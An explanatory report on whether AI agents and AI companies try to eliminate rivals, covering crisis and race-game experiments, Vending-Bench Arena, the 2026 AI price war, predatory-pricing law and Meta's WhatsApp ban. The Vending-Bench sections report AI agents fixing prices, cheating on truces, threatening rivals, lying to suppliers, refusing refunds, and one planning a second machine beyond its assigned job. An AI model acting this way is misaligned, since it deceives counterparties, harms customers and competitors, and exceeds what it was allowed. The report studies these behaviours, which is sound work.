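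Cutting the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, from 1 to almost 0 reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to think in writing, before it acted, about balancing its objectives against the risk of a bad reaction reduced the score by 28 percent. Asking it to think about de-escalation instead reduced the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. These additions came to fewer than 50 words in instructions of about 1,800.

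Temperature doesn't change a country's goals or what it stands to gain, so some of the original escalation was probably noise. The scoring magnified this noise because each action scored between −2 and 60, so one stray violent choice raised the average far more than a stray peaceful one lowered it. The effect of the de-escalation request is less surprising, since it gave the model an explicit aim. Elbaum and Panter didn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their other objectives, so restraint may have hindered those. They also tested only one model, although they chose it partly because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

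### Leaders and followers in a development race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play a race game that Fernández Domingos and Han had run with people. Unsafe development is faster and earns more in each round, but it can make the winner lose everything. When seven models each played a two-player race against a copy of themselves, they chose unsafe development at very different rates over the first five rounds.

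| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average, but people varied much more. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven patterns of play. The human players' races included all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's races fit only two.

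Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly every time when the maximum risk of losing everything was 10 percent, and almost never when it was 90 percent. This fits the payoffs, because two companies that always play Unsafe earn slightly more than two that always play Safe at the lower risk, and far less at the higher risk. The Gemini models also became more careful as the risk rose, while GPT-5-nano was cautious throughout.

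The comparison of leaders with followers covers only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, in races with three to five players. Some instructions also specified the company executive's attitude to risk.

| Executive's attitude to risk | GPT-5-nano, leading | GPT-5-nano, last | GPT-5.4-nano, leading | GPT-5.4-nano, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 20% | 33% | 84% | 87% |
| Cautious | 6% | 12% | 3% | 0% |
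| Moderate | 41% | 33% | 96% | 91% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The figures of 0 and 100 percent come from only 9 and 18 decisions. With no stated attitude to risk, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last, as a follower afraid of losing might. With a moderate or risk-seeking executive, the leaders took more risks.

Pham and colleagues doubt that being ahead caused the reversal. As in the human races, companies that often choose Unsafe are more likely to be in front. The study's definition of a leader biases the result in the other direction, because it includes companies tied for first. If every company always plays Safe, they stay tied and all count as cautious leaders. An experimenter could avoid both problems by assigning each company's starting position at random.

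The executive's attitude to risk, set by a sentence in the agent's instructions, affected play much more than whether the company was ahead or behind. Across seven models, changing that attitude from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The human players' own attitudes to risk, by contrast, had hardly predicted their play.

### Whether the agents understand the game

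An agent can respond to the gain from exit only if it can roughly estimate it. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that was not one of the seven.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recalling the rules | 97% |
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Working out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstructing the current state of the race | 37% |
| Updating the state after a move | 22% |
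| Calculating an expected payoff | 17% |

The model knew the rules but couldn't apply them over several rounds. Its choices also depended on irrelevant details. Pham and colleagues retold the race through different stories and replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Six of the stories changed how the model played, by up to 34 percentage points, when P meant Safe, but none did when Q meant Safe. The model had failed a comprehension test in these versions, so its moves are weak evidence of what it was trying to achieve.

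Larger models may do better. Claude Opus 5's sharp response to risk suggests that it understood well what it stood to lose from each choice. But a model that explains its aggression fluently may still have miscalculated, and none of the other experiments included a comparable test.

A model's behaviour in one game is also a poor guide to its behaviour in another. GPT-5.2 was the most passive model in Payne's open-ended games, yet it launched in all 90 of Touchent's English runs. One reason may be that Touchent's decision came in the final round, just before a deadline fixed the result. Deadlines had also made GPT-5.2 aggressive in Payne's games. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its open-ended games in Payne's tournament by escalating, while a Sonnet model was the most peaceful in Chupilkin's experiment. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the exact rates matter less than which changes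 to a game raise or lower them.

### A better test of the gain from exit

In the experiments by Payne, Chupilkin and Touchent, the game ended as soon as one side had eliminated or attacked the other, so the winner never got to use the market, territory or resource without a rival. A better test would let the survivor keep playing alone and state how many points that was worth.

Suppose two agents earn 50 points each if they share, and an attacker gets 20 if its rival stays and fights. The experimenter could then vary how many points an agent earns alone and the chance that an attack makes the rival leave.

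| Version | Attacker's points if the rival leaves | Chance that the rival leaves | Average points from attacking | Points from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong side, small gain from exit | 80 | 40% | 44 | 50 |
| Strong side, large gain from exit | 140 | 40% | 68 | 50 |
| Strong side, exit impossible | 140 | 0% | 20 | 50 |
| Weak side, large gain from exit | 140 | 10% | 32 | 50 |

An agent that only maximizes points should attack in the second version and share in the other three. Each agent should play both the strong and the weak side, so that the experimenter doesn't mistake a model's general tendencies for the effect of strength. With 100 games of each version, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about 14 percentage points between two versions.

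The experimenter should also run every version with different instructions, such as "earn as many points as you can" and "beat your rival", and with different labels and languages. Before each game, the agent should have to calculate the average result of an attack. Another set of games could measure fear by varying whether the rival can strike first. If an agent passed the calculation test but still attacked as often for a gain of 30 points as for 90, or attacked a rival that could never leave, the gain from the rival's exit would not be its reason for attacking.

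## Experiments with AI agents in markets

Unlike the winner of a simulated crisis, an AI agent that runs a business keeps selling after a rival leaves the market, so it can profit from the rival's absence. Agents in recent market experiments have mostly tried to fix prices with their rivals, but a few have tried to make a rival leave the market or depend on them.

The agents in the main experiment start as equals. One becomes dominant only by building up more cash or better supplies than the others.

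### Vending machines side by side

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a language model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers online, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. If it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, its run ends early. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent is told to maximise its profits and bank balance, and that only its year-end balance counts.

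In Vending-Bench Arena, several AI agents run vending machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade goods and send money, but Andon Labs, the company that runs the test, scores each one separately. Inc. Russia reports that in the July 2026 round, the agents knew their competitors were AIs but not which model was behind each human name. They could also complain to management, which never stepped in.

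TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes the mission as making more money than the other models, which would make any harm to a rival worthwhile. The instructions Andon Labs has published for the solo test don't include this goal. At least one version included the instruction to "do whatever it takes", which doesn't change the payoffs but may suggest that ordinary rules don't apply.

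Press reports often confuse the solo test with the Arena. TechRepublic presents Claude Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 as the result of a year of competition, but the model earned it with no competitors. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that these scores are averages of five runs per model. A solo score can't show whether tactics against rivals worked, but comparing it with an Arena score gives a rough idea of how much more a model would earn without rivals.

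The July Arena balances below come from TechFeed, and the balances for the last three models come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | about $2,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | about $4,200 |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | $3,898 |
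| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | $2,607 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | $1,141 |

The last column is a crude estimate of how much a model would gain if its rivals left. It compares a year with two rivals to a year with none, the two settings may have different customers, and each average comes from a handful of runs. The estimated gain doesn't predict how a model treated its rivals. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol both stood to gain about $4,000, but Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games, while GPT-6 Sol did not collude in any of its four.

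### Price agreements and broken truces

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, talked all three of its rivals into a price agreement, with prices of $2.50 and $3.00, according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that it wrote "My pricing coordination worked!" after the price of bottled water rose to $3. Opus 4.6 also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers and denied it months later. When one of them ran short of stock, it sold goods to that rival at markups of 22 to 75 percent. These tactics hurt the rivals but didn't require them to leave the market, and Opus 4.6 could only sell marked-up goods to a rival that was still in business.

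Its successor Opus 4.8 formed cartels less often. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes one case in which it agreed to a price-fixing deal and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It also threatened agents that broke such deals. In one email, it pointed out that it and a partner had much larger reserves than a third agent, Eastport, which "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom."

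That is the "long purse" argument from the theory of predation, made by the stronger side. But Opus 4.8 made the threat to get Eastport to put its prices back up and stay in the cartel. If it had carried out the threat, someone who saw only the prices would have thought it was trying to bankrupt a weaker competitor.

In June, Andon Labs tested Claude Fable 5 in five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The lab's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such offers, but GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances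 to collude, but a larger share of its emails were also about coordination.

Fable 5 considered one of its price-fixing proposals because it and another agent were "both getting squeezed by penny wars", in which competitors keep undercutting each other by a cent. In the Arena, customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a tiny price cut can take nearly all of a rival's sales. Price wars therefore cost all the sellers money, but any agreement to end them is tempting to break for the same reason.

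Inc. Russia reports that in July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks that sellers bought for $1.50. After the other sellers agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14.

Suppose three agents sell 30 bottles a day between them. If all three keep to the agreement, each sells 10 and earns $6.50 a day. An agent that cheats by charging $2.14 sells all 30 and earns $19.20 that day, a gain of $12.70. If the others then match its price, each agent earns $6.40 a day, so the cheater loses only 10 cents a day from then on. If they instead sell at cost for two days, the cheater forgoes $13 in profit, which is more than it gained. A short, severe price war can therefore protect a cartel, while a mild response like Opus's leaves cheating profitable.

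TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over the whole July round, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Opus 5 may have broken more because it made more, but the reports don't include how many truces each model made. Breaking a truce is also weak evidence that a model is trying to drive a rival out of business, since in the example the whole gain from cheating comes from taking customers from rivals that are still operating.

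### Paying a rival to leave, or keeping it dependent

In the most direct case of an agent seeking a rival's exit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 paid competitors to "exit markets" and raised its prices once it had the market to itself, according to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*. This is close to John McGee's view that a sensible monopolist would buy its rivals rather than fight them. But the account is second-hand and leaves out how often this happened and how much Sonnet paid. A "market" here may also mean a single product, which a competitor could easily start selling again.

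Whether such a deal pays depends on what the rival would earn by staying. Suppose a single seller could earn $20 a day. If two agents keep a price agreement and earn $10 each, the rival won't leave for less than $10 a day, which leaves the buyer with the same $10 it already earned. If they are in a price war and earn $2 each, the rival may leave for a little over $2 a day, and the buyer keeps nearly $18.

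An agent that means to buy out a rival therefore has a reason to start a price war first, as American Tobacco did through the companies it secretly controlled. Sonnet undercut one competitor, but Blockworks says it did so to make that competitor accept a proposal to cooperate. Paying a rival to leave the market can also make sense when both sides would otherwise keep cheating on their agreements, because a rival that has really left can't undercut anyone.

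A price war alone would be a slow way to force a rival out of the Arena. If the starting balance and daily fee are the same as in the solo test, an agent that stopped trading on the first day could pay the fee for 250 days. Its run would end about 260 days into the year, leaving the winner little more than three months to earn back its losses. An agent that had spent its cash on stock it couldn't sell would fail sooner. But a careful one could stop trading for a while and return when prices recovered, which is what McGee expected real companies to do.

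Fable 5 planned instead to become one rival's wholesaler, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", and then dictate his prices. An agent in that position can be worse off if the rival exits, because it profits both from its sales to the rival and from the higher prices the rival has to charge. Opus 5 tried something similar in July. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 offered competitors wholesale discounts only if they charged retail prices that suited it, and threatened a price war if they refused. It also planned to set up a second machine, although its job was to run one.

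GPT-5.6 Sol made a cruder attempt to get rid of a competitor. After Opus 5 matched its price of $2.14, Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking the agreement, which Sol had broken first. Sol had almost nothing to lose by complaining, so even a small chance of getting Opus disqualified could have made it worthwhile. The complaint may also just have been an attempt to get Opus to raise its price again.

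### Winning without collusion

Several models that fixed prices and controlled rivals in the Arena lost, which suggests that these tactics were not the best way to make money there. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7, which had lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes its description of GPT-5.5's "clean tactics" from Sam Altman, the head of the company that made the model, but Andon Labs, which ran the test, agrees with him. It later called the earlier GPT models its example of scoring well without misconduct. In June, GPT-5.5 refused every invitation to collude from Fable 5 and finished ahead of it.

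On Andon Labs' solo leaderboard, Opus 4.7 averaged $10,937 and GPT-5.5 only $7,524, but GPT-5.5 finished ahead when they competed. The same reversal happened in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5. One reason may be that careful pricing matters more when customers can walk to the next machine. Opus 4.8, for example, kept charging much more for a Coke than its competitors did, even after sales had stopped, and justified this as "premium positioning".

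Honesty towards customers didn't stop a model from winning. Over six games in July, GPT-5.6 Sol came first despite paying its customers $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. Sol did behave badly in other ways, since it had proposed a cartel and then cheated on it.

The models' behaviour has changed quickly between versions. By September, Opus 5.5 had considered colluding about thirty times and refused every time. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude either, though all three models lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games. Opus 5.5 faced different opponents from Opus 5, but it rejected ideas for collusion from its own reasoning, so a lack of willing partners can't fully explain the change, and its training is a more likely explanation. As in Payne's simulated crises, models with similar incentives behaved very differently.

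The models' written reasoning provides some evidence of their motives, which a company's prices can't. Opus 4.8 once rejected collusion because it was "risky and probably against the rules", while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money because there was no clear penalty. If agents hold back mainly because they fear a penalty, they may become more aggressive when they learn that nobody is enforcing the rules.

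This reasoning can also mislead. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same game it considered proposing it as "market stabilization". The agents often knew they were in a simulation and sometimes used this as an excuse. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doesn't think the artificial setting is a reason to dismiss the results entirely. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, while nobody has shown that current models can.

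### Markets with a known equilibrium

Nobody has worked out the equilibrium of a year in the Arena, so it is hard to say whether an agent there charges too much or too little. Simpler markets make the comparison possible. In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, so producing more is the aggressive move. In a 2026 experiment in which language models ran five such firms, the four large firms produced less than in equilibrium, and only the smallest produced more.

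To see why a small firm might do this, suppose the price is 100 minus total output, four large firms have a unit cost of 20, and a small one has a unit cost of 30.

| | Equilibrium | Large firms hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each large firm | 15 | 12 |
| Output of the small firm | 5 | 11 |
| Price | 35 | 41 |
| Profit of each large firm | 225 | 252 |
| Profit of the small firm | 25 | 121 |

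When the large firms hold back, the small firm does best by more than doubling its output. It does this to take advantage of the higher price, not to attack its rivals, and all five firms earn more than in equilibrium. The large firms' restraint is harder to explain by immediate profit, because any one of them could raise its profit from 252 to about 272 by producing 16.5 while the others kept their output unchanged. Each large firm needs some reason to expect the others to hold back too.

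If the smallest firm in the experiment was responding in this way, its high output was not a sign of aggression. The dominant firms were less aggressive than equilibrium predicts, much like those in Isaac and Smith's experiments with people. The pattern also resembles what happens in real cartels, where small producers often profit most by letting the big ones keep the price up.

Research on price competition from October 2026 also found that language-model agents charged more than the equilibrium price, but how much more depended on how they were deployed. A model's tendency to collude is therefore not fixed, and a company that uses a pricing agent may affect prices through deployment choices unrelated to its costs or rivals.

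*Sticky Collusion* found that collusion ended when one partner was replaced. This suggests the agents' restraint depended on their history with a particular partner. It also gives a colluding agent a reason to keep its rival in business, since the agent would have to build trust again with any replacement, possibly after another price war.

### Why agents settle more often than they attack

An agent that can't force its rivals out of the market can raise its profits mainly by taking their customers or by getting everyone to charge more. Undercutting works only until the others respond, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has good reason to seek a truce. Under a truce, sharing the market is more profitable, so the agent would gain less if its rivals left. In the buyout example, having the market alone is worth $18 a day more than a price war, but only $10 more than a price agreement.

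The possibility of exit can change this. In *Algorithmic Predation*, learning programs with much lower costs than their rivals gave up profit early on, and those rivals left for good. Driving out a rival brings some of the same reward in the Arena, since a bankrupt agent stays out for the rest of the year. But no agent there has such a large cost advantage, and the agents can talk to each other. Both differences make reaching a deal more attractive than fighting.

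There is much more evidence that language-model agents collude than that they try to remove rivals. Several models in the Arena fixed prices, some in game after game, and agents in the simpler markets also kept prices high or output low. The evidence on removal consists mainly of GPT-5.6 Sol's request to have Opus 5 disqualified and one second-hand report about Sonnet 4.6. Fable 5's plan for a dependent customer is related, but it would have kept the rival in business.

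The June, July and September rounds had five, six and four games, 15 in all. An agent makes thousands of decisions in each game, but they aren't independent, because one early quarrel can shape the rest of the year. If a tactic appears in one game out of five, its true frequency could be anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Each round also had a different set of models, so the games can't simply be combined to get a better estimate for any one model.

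## What AI companies have done to rivals

The AI agents in Vending-Bench often wrote down why they cut a price or proposed a truce. AI companies publish their prices and contract terms, but their private reasons usually become public only in court, if at all. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic spent half a year cutting prices against each other, and Meta barred competing AI assistants from WhatsApp.

### Six months of price cuts

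OpenAI was considering drastic price cuts in June and expected Anthropic to make similar ones. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI thought it would have an advantage in a price war because it had secured computing power for far less than companies had to pay by then.

The table gives prices per million tokens. Most come from Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), and the November prices come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). From largest to smallest, OpenAI's models are Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's are Fable, Opus and Sonnet.

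| Date | Company | Move | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI | Announces GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 |
| 30 June | Anthropic | Releases Sonnet 5 at a temporary price | $2 | $10 |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Releases Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |
| 30 July | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 and $6 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| 10 August | Anthropic | Makes Sonnet 5's price permanent | $2 | $10 |
| 21 August | OpenAI | Cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $4 | $20 |
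| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| 17 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

These prices exaggerate some of the differences. A coding agent rereads the whole conversation at every step, and AI companies charge much less for text they have processed and stored in a cache. Woolf estimates that these cached tokens make up 96 to 99 percent of the tokens coding agents use. On 22 September, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 both cost $0.20 per million cached tokens. A coding session with 10 million cached tokens, 200,000 new input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would have cost $4.80 with Opus 5.5 and $3.40 with GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI's model was 29 percent cheaper for this work, not 50 percent. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol with a cache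 price of $0.10, which cut the session's cost to $2.40.

OpenAI and Anthropic charged the same prices for their most expensive models. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both cost $10 and $50 in September, and their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both cost $8 and $40 in November. GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10, the same as OpenAI had charged for Sol since September. Higgins nonetheless writes, in *Downward momentum on AI prices could be coming*, that OpenAI undercut Anthropic with GPT-6.2 in the week Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

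### Whether the stronger company started it

In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion, almost three times Anthropic's. Minval's *Битва ИИ-гигантов* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist, reports that Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI. Goldman Sachs, a bank that worked on Anthropic's share sale, expects Anthropic to take in $53 billion in 2026, while OpenAI should take in about $35 billion. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI leaves out the share those companies keep. By June, investors also valued Anthropic more highly, at $965 billion against $852 billion for OpenAI, according to Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

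Anthropic owed its lead to coding agents, which it sells mostly to businesses, while OpenAI still had the most popular chatbot. The prices in the table are mainly for businesses and software developers, a market where OpenAI was the follower and made the deepest cuts. The price war is therefore better evidence of how a follower attacks than of why a dominant actor does, unless the cuts were aimed at a rival weaker than OpenAI.

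OpenAI and Anthropic also had weaker rivals they could target. Both had far more money than most developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and their best models were several months ahead. OpenAI may have been the follower against Anthropic and the dominant actor against everyone else, so the same prices could serve different purposes against different rivals.

### Four explanations for the cuts

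OpenAI attributes its 80 percent cut in Luna's price to lower costs. It reported on 30 July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped engineers reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent and make token generation over 15 percent more efficient. If these gains are separate and apply equally to Luna, each token became about 30 percent cheaper to produce. The new price would then cover the new cost if the old price had been at least 3.5 times the old cost.

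That markup is large but not impossible. The Chinese commentator 研外之意, in *OpenAI 的大模型价格战，历史早已写过结局*, cites a report that OpenAI had found a way to halve its inference costs. If so, an old price of 2.5 times cost would have been enough. But OpenAI also credited years of earlier improvements, which would already have lowered costs when it set Luna's first price, and Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that the cut came only three weeks after launch. Either OpenAI set the first price much higher than it needed to, or it based the second on something other than cost.

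Lower costs help explain why both companies cut prices at the same time. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needed less computing power than Opus 5 and that the price reflected this. *What AI slowdown?* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) quotes almost identical promises from the two companies to pass savings on to customers. The price cuts may not have been a financial sacrifice. On Vercel, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, the average cost per token had fallen to 43 percent of its April level by October, but total spending had risen.

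Cheap Chinese models better explain the size of Luna's price cut. DeepSeek's share of usage on Vercel rose from 1 percent in April to 17 percent in May. A start-up in the Wall Street Journal's article found that DeepSeek's model handled email and calendars as well as Anthropic's Sonnet did, at a tenth of the price. OpenAI's announcement charted quality against cost per task, and Woolf notes that at its old price Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro on that chart.

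On 30 July, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent and Terra's by 20 percent, and left Sol's unchanged. This pattern also suggests that OpenAI was responding to competition, because Luna had the largest cut and competed most directly with open-weight models. If falling costs had driven the cuts, Sol should have become cheaper too, since OpenAI's efficiency figures came from work on serving its models in general. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes the American companies as fighting to keep customers who were switching to cheaper Chinese alternatives.

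Sol's price fell three weeks later, and here Anthropic was the more obvious rival. Anthropic's Opus 5 had launched in July at $25 per million output tokens, when Sol cost $30. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the August price of $20 as a promotion that would last until at least 21 November. A temporary discount is a normal way to get customers to try a product, and Woolf writes that trying another AI model takes one click in many coding tools.

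The discounts seem to have worked. OpenAI told investors that its revenue from businesses doubled between the second and third quarters, and The Economist attributes part of that growth to discounts meant to make OpenAI's products more attractive than Anthropic's. A company that wins customers this quickly can profit from discounts without driving its rival out of the market.

Anthropic's response looks defensive. In July, 研外之意 argued that Anthropic's business customers cared more about reliability than price. It said that if Anthropic let Sonnet 5's introductory price rise from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 after 31 August, as planned, that would show the company didn't need to match OpenAI's price cuts. Anthropic instead made the lower price permanent three weeks before the increase was due.

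The remaining explanation is that OpenAI hoped to outlast Anthropic. The best evidence is that OpenAI believed cheap computing power gave it an advantage, since a firm that expects to lose less in a price war has more reason to start one. The timing was also suggestive, because both companies were preparing to sell shares. In Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein's model, a predator does the most damage when its rival's investors are watching for poor results.

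But OpenAI was poorly placed for a long price war. According to 研外之意, who cites no company accounts, OpenAI had an operating loss of $9.3 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter. Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI had about $73 billion in cash, enough for roughly two years of losses at that rate. The losses show that OpenAI needed outside money more than Anthropic did, but they came before the summer's price cuts, so they don't show that the new prices were below cost.

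Anthropic's investors weren't deterred either. After five months of falling prices, the company sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November, according to the Associated Press, so if OpenAI meant to cut off its rival's funding, it failed.

Even a successful campaign would have been hard to profit from. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, an opinion piece, argues that cheap open-weight models can already do most of what customers want, which limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can ever charge. Those models would remain available even if their developers were gone, and Google would also remain. Google priced Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 and $10 until the end of November, half its normal price.

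Pressure from Chinese models best explains Luna's price cut, and OpenAI's wish to win back business customers best explains Sol's. Lower costs made both cuts easier to afford. Some people at OpenAI may also have hoped to weaken Anthropic for good, but that motive isn't needed to explain anything in the public record.

### Two legal tests

American courts judge low prices by a test from the 1993 Supreme Court case *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*. After the cigarette maker Liggett introduced cheap generic cigarettes, Brown & Williamson responded with deep discounts. On the evidence the jury accepted, it sold below cost for 18 months. Liggett argued that Brown & Williamson was trying to make Liggett raise its prices. Claude Opus 4.8 similarly threatened Eastport with a price war to make it rejoin a cartel.

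The Court said that anyone who sues over low prices must prove that the prices are below "an appropriate measure" of the seller's costs and that the seller has a realistic chance of recouping its losses later. Liggett lost on the second point, even though a jury had found that Brown & Williamson intended to harm competition. The company never had more than 12 percent of the market, so it could recoup only if the other big cigarette makers kept their prices high too, and the Court saw too little evidence that they would.

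The European test for predatory pricing comes from a case with a clearer threat. AKZO, a Dutch chemical company, had about half of the European market for organic peroxides, which are used in making plastics and treating flour. When a small British firm called ECS began selling to plastics makers, AKZO threatened to undercut it in the flour business unless it withdrew from plastics, then carried out the threat. In 1991, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a dominant firm abuses its position if it charges less than its average variable cost. A price above that but below average total cost, which includes fixed costs, is an abuse only if it is part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. The Court later confirmed that regulators needn't prove the firm could recover its losses.

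AI models have high fixed costs, mainly for training, so the choice of cost measure matters a lot. Suppose a company charges $10 per million output tokens. The table shows how the tests would treat that price at different costs, assuming that an American court uses average variable cost, as many do.

| Cost of serving the model | Cost including training | United States | EU, if the seller is dominant |
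|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $9 | Lawful | Normally lawful |
| $6 | $15 | Lawful | Unlawful if part of a plan to eliminate a rival |
| $12 | $21 | Unlawful if recoupment is likely | Unlawful |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows which row describes GPT-6 Sol. An investigator would need to know the cost of serving each model, the discounts large customers get, and how much customers on flat monthly subscriptions use each model. Company-wide accounts are little help because they combine the cost of serving current models with the cost of training future ones.

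It is also unclear how to price the computing power. If OpenAI rents chips under an old contract at half today's price, a token may cost $6 by its own accounts but $12 at the chip price a newcomer has to pay. The *AKZO* test uses the dominant firm's own costs, so OpenAI's price would be above variable cost even if no newcomer could match it.

OpenAI would probably escape both tests anyway. In Europe, a regulator would first have to show that it was dominant, which would be difficult because it trailed its main rival among business customers. In the United States, its position resembles Brown & Williamson's, because it could recoup its losses only if Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers all left the market or stopped competing on price. Anthropic, with a larger share of business sales, would be easier to call dominant, but it mostly cut prices second and by less.

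China has tried to restrain price wars more directly. In May 2024, soon after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu cut their prices, with Alibaba reducing one model's price by 97 percent and Baidu making two models free. China's Price Law already banned selling below cost to drive out competitors or monopolise a market, even for firms that aren't dominant. In 2025, the government began a campaign against "involution", its term for competition so fierce that everyone loses. It proposed clearer rules on below-cost selling, and from October it banned online platforms from forcing merchants to sell at a loss. The campaign mainly targeted industries such as electric cars, solar panels and food delivery, and Chinese AI is still cheap. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November 2026 at $1.50 and $4.50. That price may well be above cost, and a regulator who wanted to stop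 the price war would lack cost data, just as an American court would.

### How Meta removed its rivals from WhatsApp

A company that controls access to customers can get rid of rivals without a price war. Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT and other AI assistants inside WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app, through an interface that lets businesses connect their systems to the app. On 15 October 2025, Meta announced new terms that banned "AI providers" from using this interface to offer general-purpose assistants. The ban covered developers of language models, AI assistants and similar technologies "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion".

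The ban took effect on 15 January. ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity had to leave WhatsApp, according to TuttoTech's *ChatGPT torna su WhatsApp in tutta Europa, dopo l'intervento della Commissione UE* (2026). Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy at the European Commission, also named two smaller assistants that had been available on WhatsApp, Luzia and Poke, in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). She said that only Meta's own assistant was left after the ban.

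The Italian Competition Authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and on 24 December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. It thought the terms could do "serious and irreparable harm" to competition before the investigation ended. The order, summarised in the authority's *A576* (2025), covered only the effects in Italy.

The European Commission had opened its own case earlier that month and sent Meta formal objections in February. On 4 March, Meta let the other assistants back in for a fee of between €0.049 and €0.13 per message. At ten messages a day, one user would cost an assistant's developer between about €15 and €39 a month, which is hard to cover if the user pays nothing. Ribera called the fee economically unsustainable for competitors, and the Commission treated it as equivalent to a ban.

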